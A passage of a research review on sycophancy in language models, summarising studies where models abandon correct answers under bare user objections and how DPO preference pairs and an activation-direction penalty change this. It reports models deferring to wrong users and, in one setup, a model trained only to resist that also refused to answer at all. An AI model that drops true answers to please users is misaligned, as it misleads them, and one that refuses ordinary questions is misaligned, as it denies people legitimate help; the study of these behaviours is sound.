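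Models seem to respond badly to objections that contain no new information. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges made models drop correct short answers but did not lead them to repair wrong ones. The result changes when the challenge contains information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) had either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, propose a different answer. The models had first got half of the questions wrong, and on those the proposed answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks far better on that measure alone, but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which counts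 against the idea that they agree in order to please the user.

The missing test for OLMo would compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints on both right and wrong first answers, each followed by either a bare objection or real evidence. If DPO only made the model abandon right answers more often after bare objections, it would be fair to call the change deference. If DPO also made the model better at using evidence to correct wrong answers, part of the rise in abandoned right answers would be a side effect of a useful skill.

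Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, made a similar measurement on other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped 70.5% of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong one, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when given a reference note. Qwen3-8B dropped only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%, so one model can keep far more of its right answers under pressure than another and still be nearly as good at using evidence.

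### Pairs that teach a model to hold firm

The most direct way to train a model to keep a correct answer when the user objects is to include the objection in the prompt and mark the response that keeps the answer as chosen. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), DPO on only 1,000 pairs that favoured disagreeing with a mistaken user cut the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% for Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% for Gemma-2-2B.

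A model trained to keep its right answers may learn never to change its mind. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs that reward keeping a right answer under pressure. For a joint version, they added pairs that reward correcting a wrong answer when given evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Test | Right answers dropped, pressure pairs only | Wrong answers corrected, pressure pairs only | Right answers dropped, joint | Wrong answers corrected, joint |
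|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (word problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training on pressure pairs alone reduced corrections by more than it increased firmness. Adding the second kind of pair prevented this, though the joint model dropped more right answers on AQuA than before. Qwen3-8B was already firm, and the pressure pairs made it drop more right answers on all four tests. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one alone.

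In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found that training in both directions worked better. They had two smaller models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn, and scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and the turns that followed. They then used pairs of high- and low-scoring replies to train Llama-3.1-70B, first with SFT on the better replies and then with DPO.

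| Pairs used | Right answer kept under persuasion | Wrong answer corrected | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

The model in the second row had become too resistant to changing its answers, and in some runs it refused to answer at all. A test that measured only the change after "Are you sure?" would have missed this and rated the model a success. Whether the balanced 8B model switched answers depended mostly on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. These two probabilities alone predicted its decisions 96% of the time. This rule is sensible for trivia, but it doesn't help when the user has information the model has never seen.

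### Stopping the transfer during ordinary DPO

Adding extra pairs corrects the behaviour but does not remove its cause. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing generators with similar sycophancy rates, most practically by having a judge select from a large pool. This requires measuring each generator first, so it offers little protection against a trait nobody has thought to measure.

A developer can penalise agreement if it is recognisable in the responses. In their analysis of labeller bias, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but they don't test it in training. Olmo 3's pairs contain too little visible agreement for such a penalty to act on. When Fel and colleagues adjusted the rewards of individual responses or filtered the data, the effect was about the same as lowering the learning rate. Sycophancy fell, but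 the model also learned less of what DPO was meant to teach.

They had more success with a penalty based on the model's hidden vectors. Before DPO, they compared these vectors on sycophantic and other responses to find a direction $v$ associated with sycophancy. During DPO, they estimated how much the margin on each pair depended on the hidden vector's component along $v$, and added the square of this estimate to the loss. The model can still represent sycophancy, but training discourages it from using that direction to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

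This method kept OLMo-3-7B's sycophancy near its level after SFT without changing the pairs, while average accuracy on six benchmarks rose almost as much as with ordinary DPO. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Because it acts on a direction instead of particular examples, nobody has to find the pairs responsible. However, someone has to name the trait in advance, and benchmark accuracy alone would not show whether the model had also become less willing to accept a valid correction.
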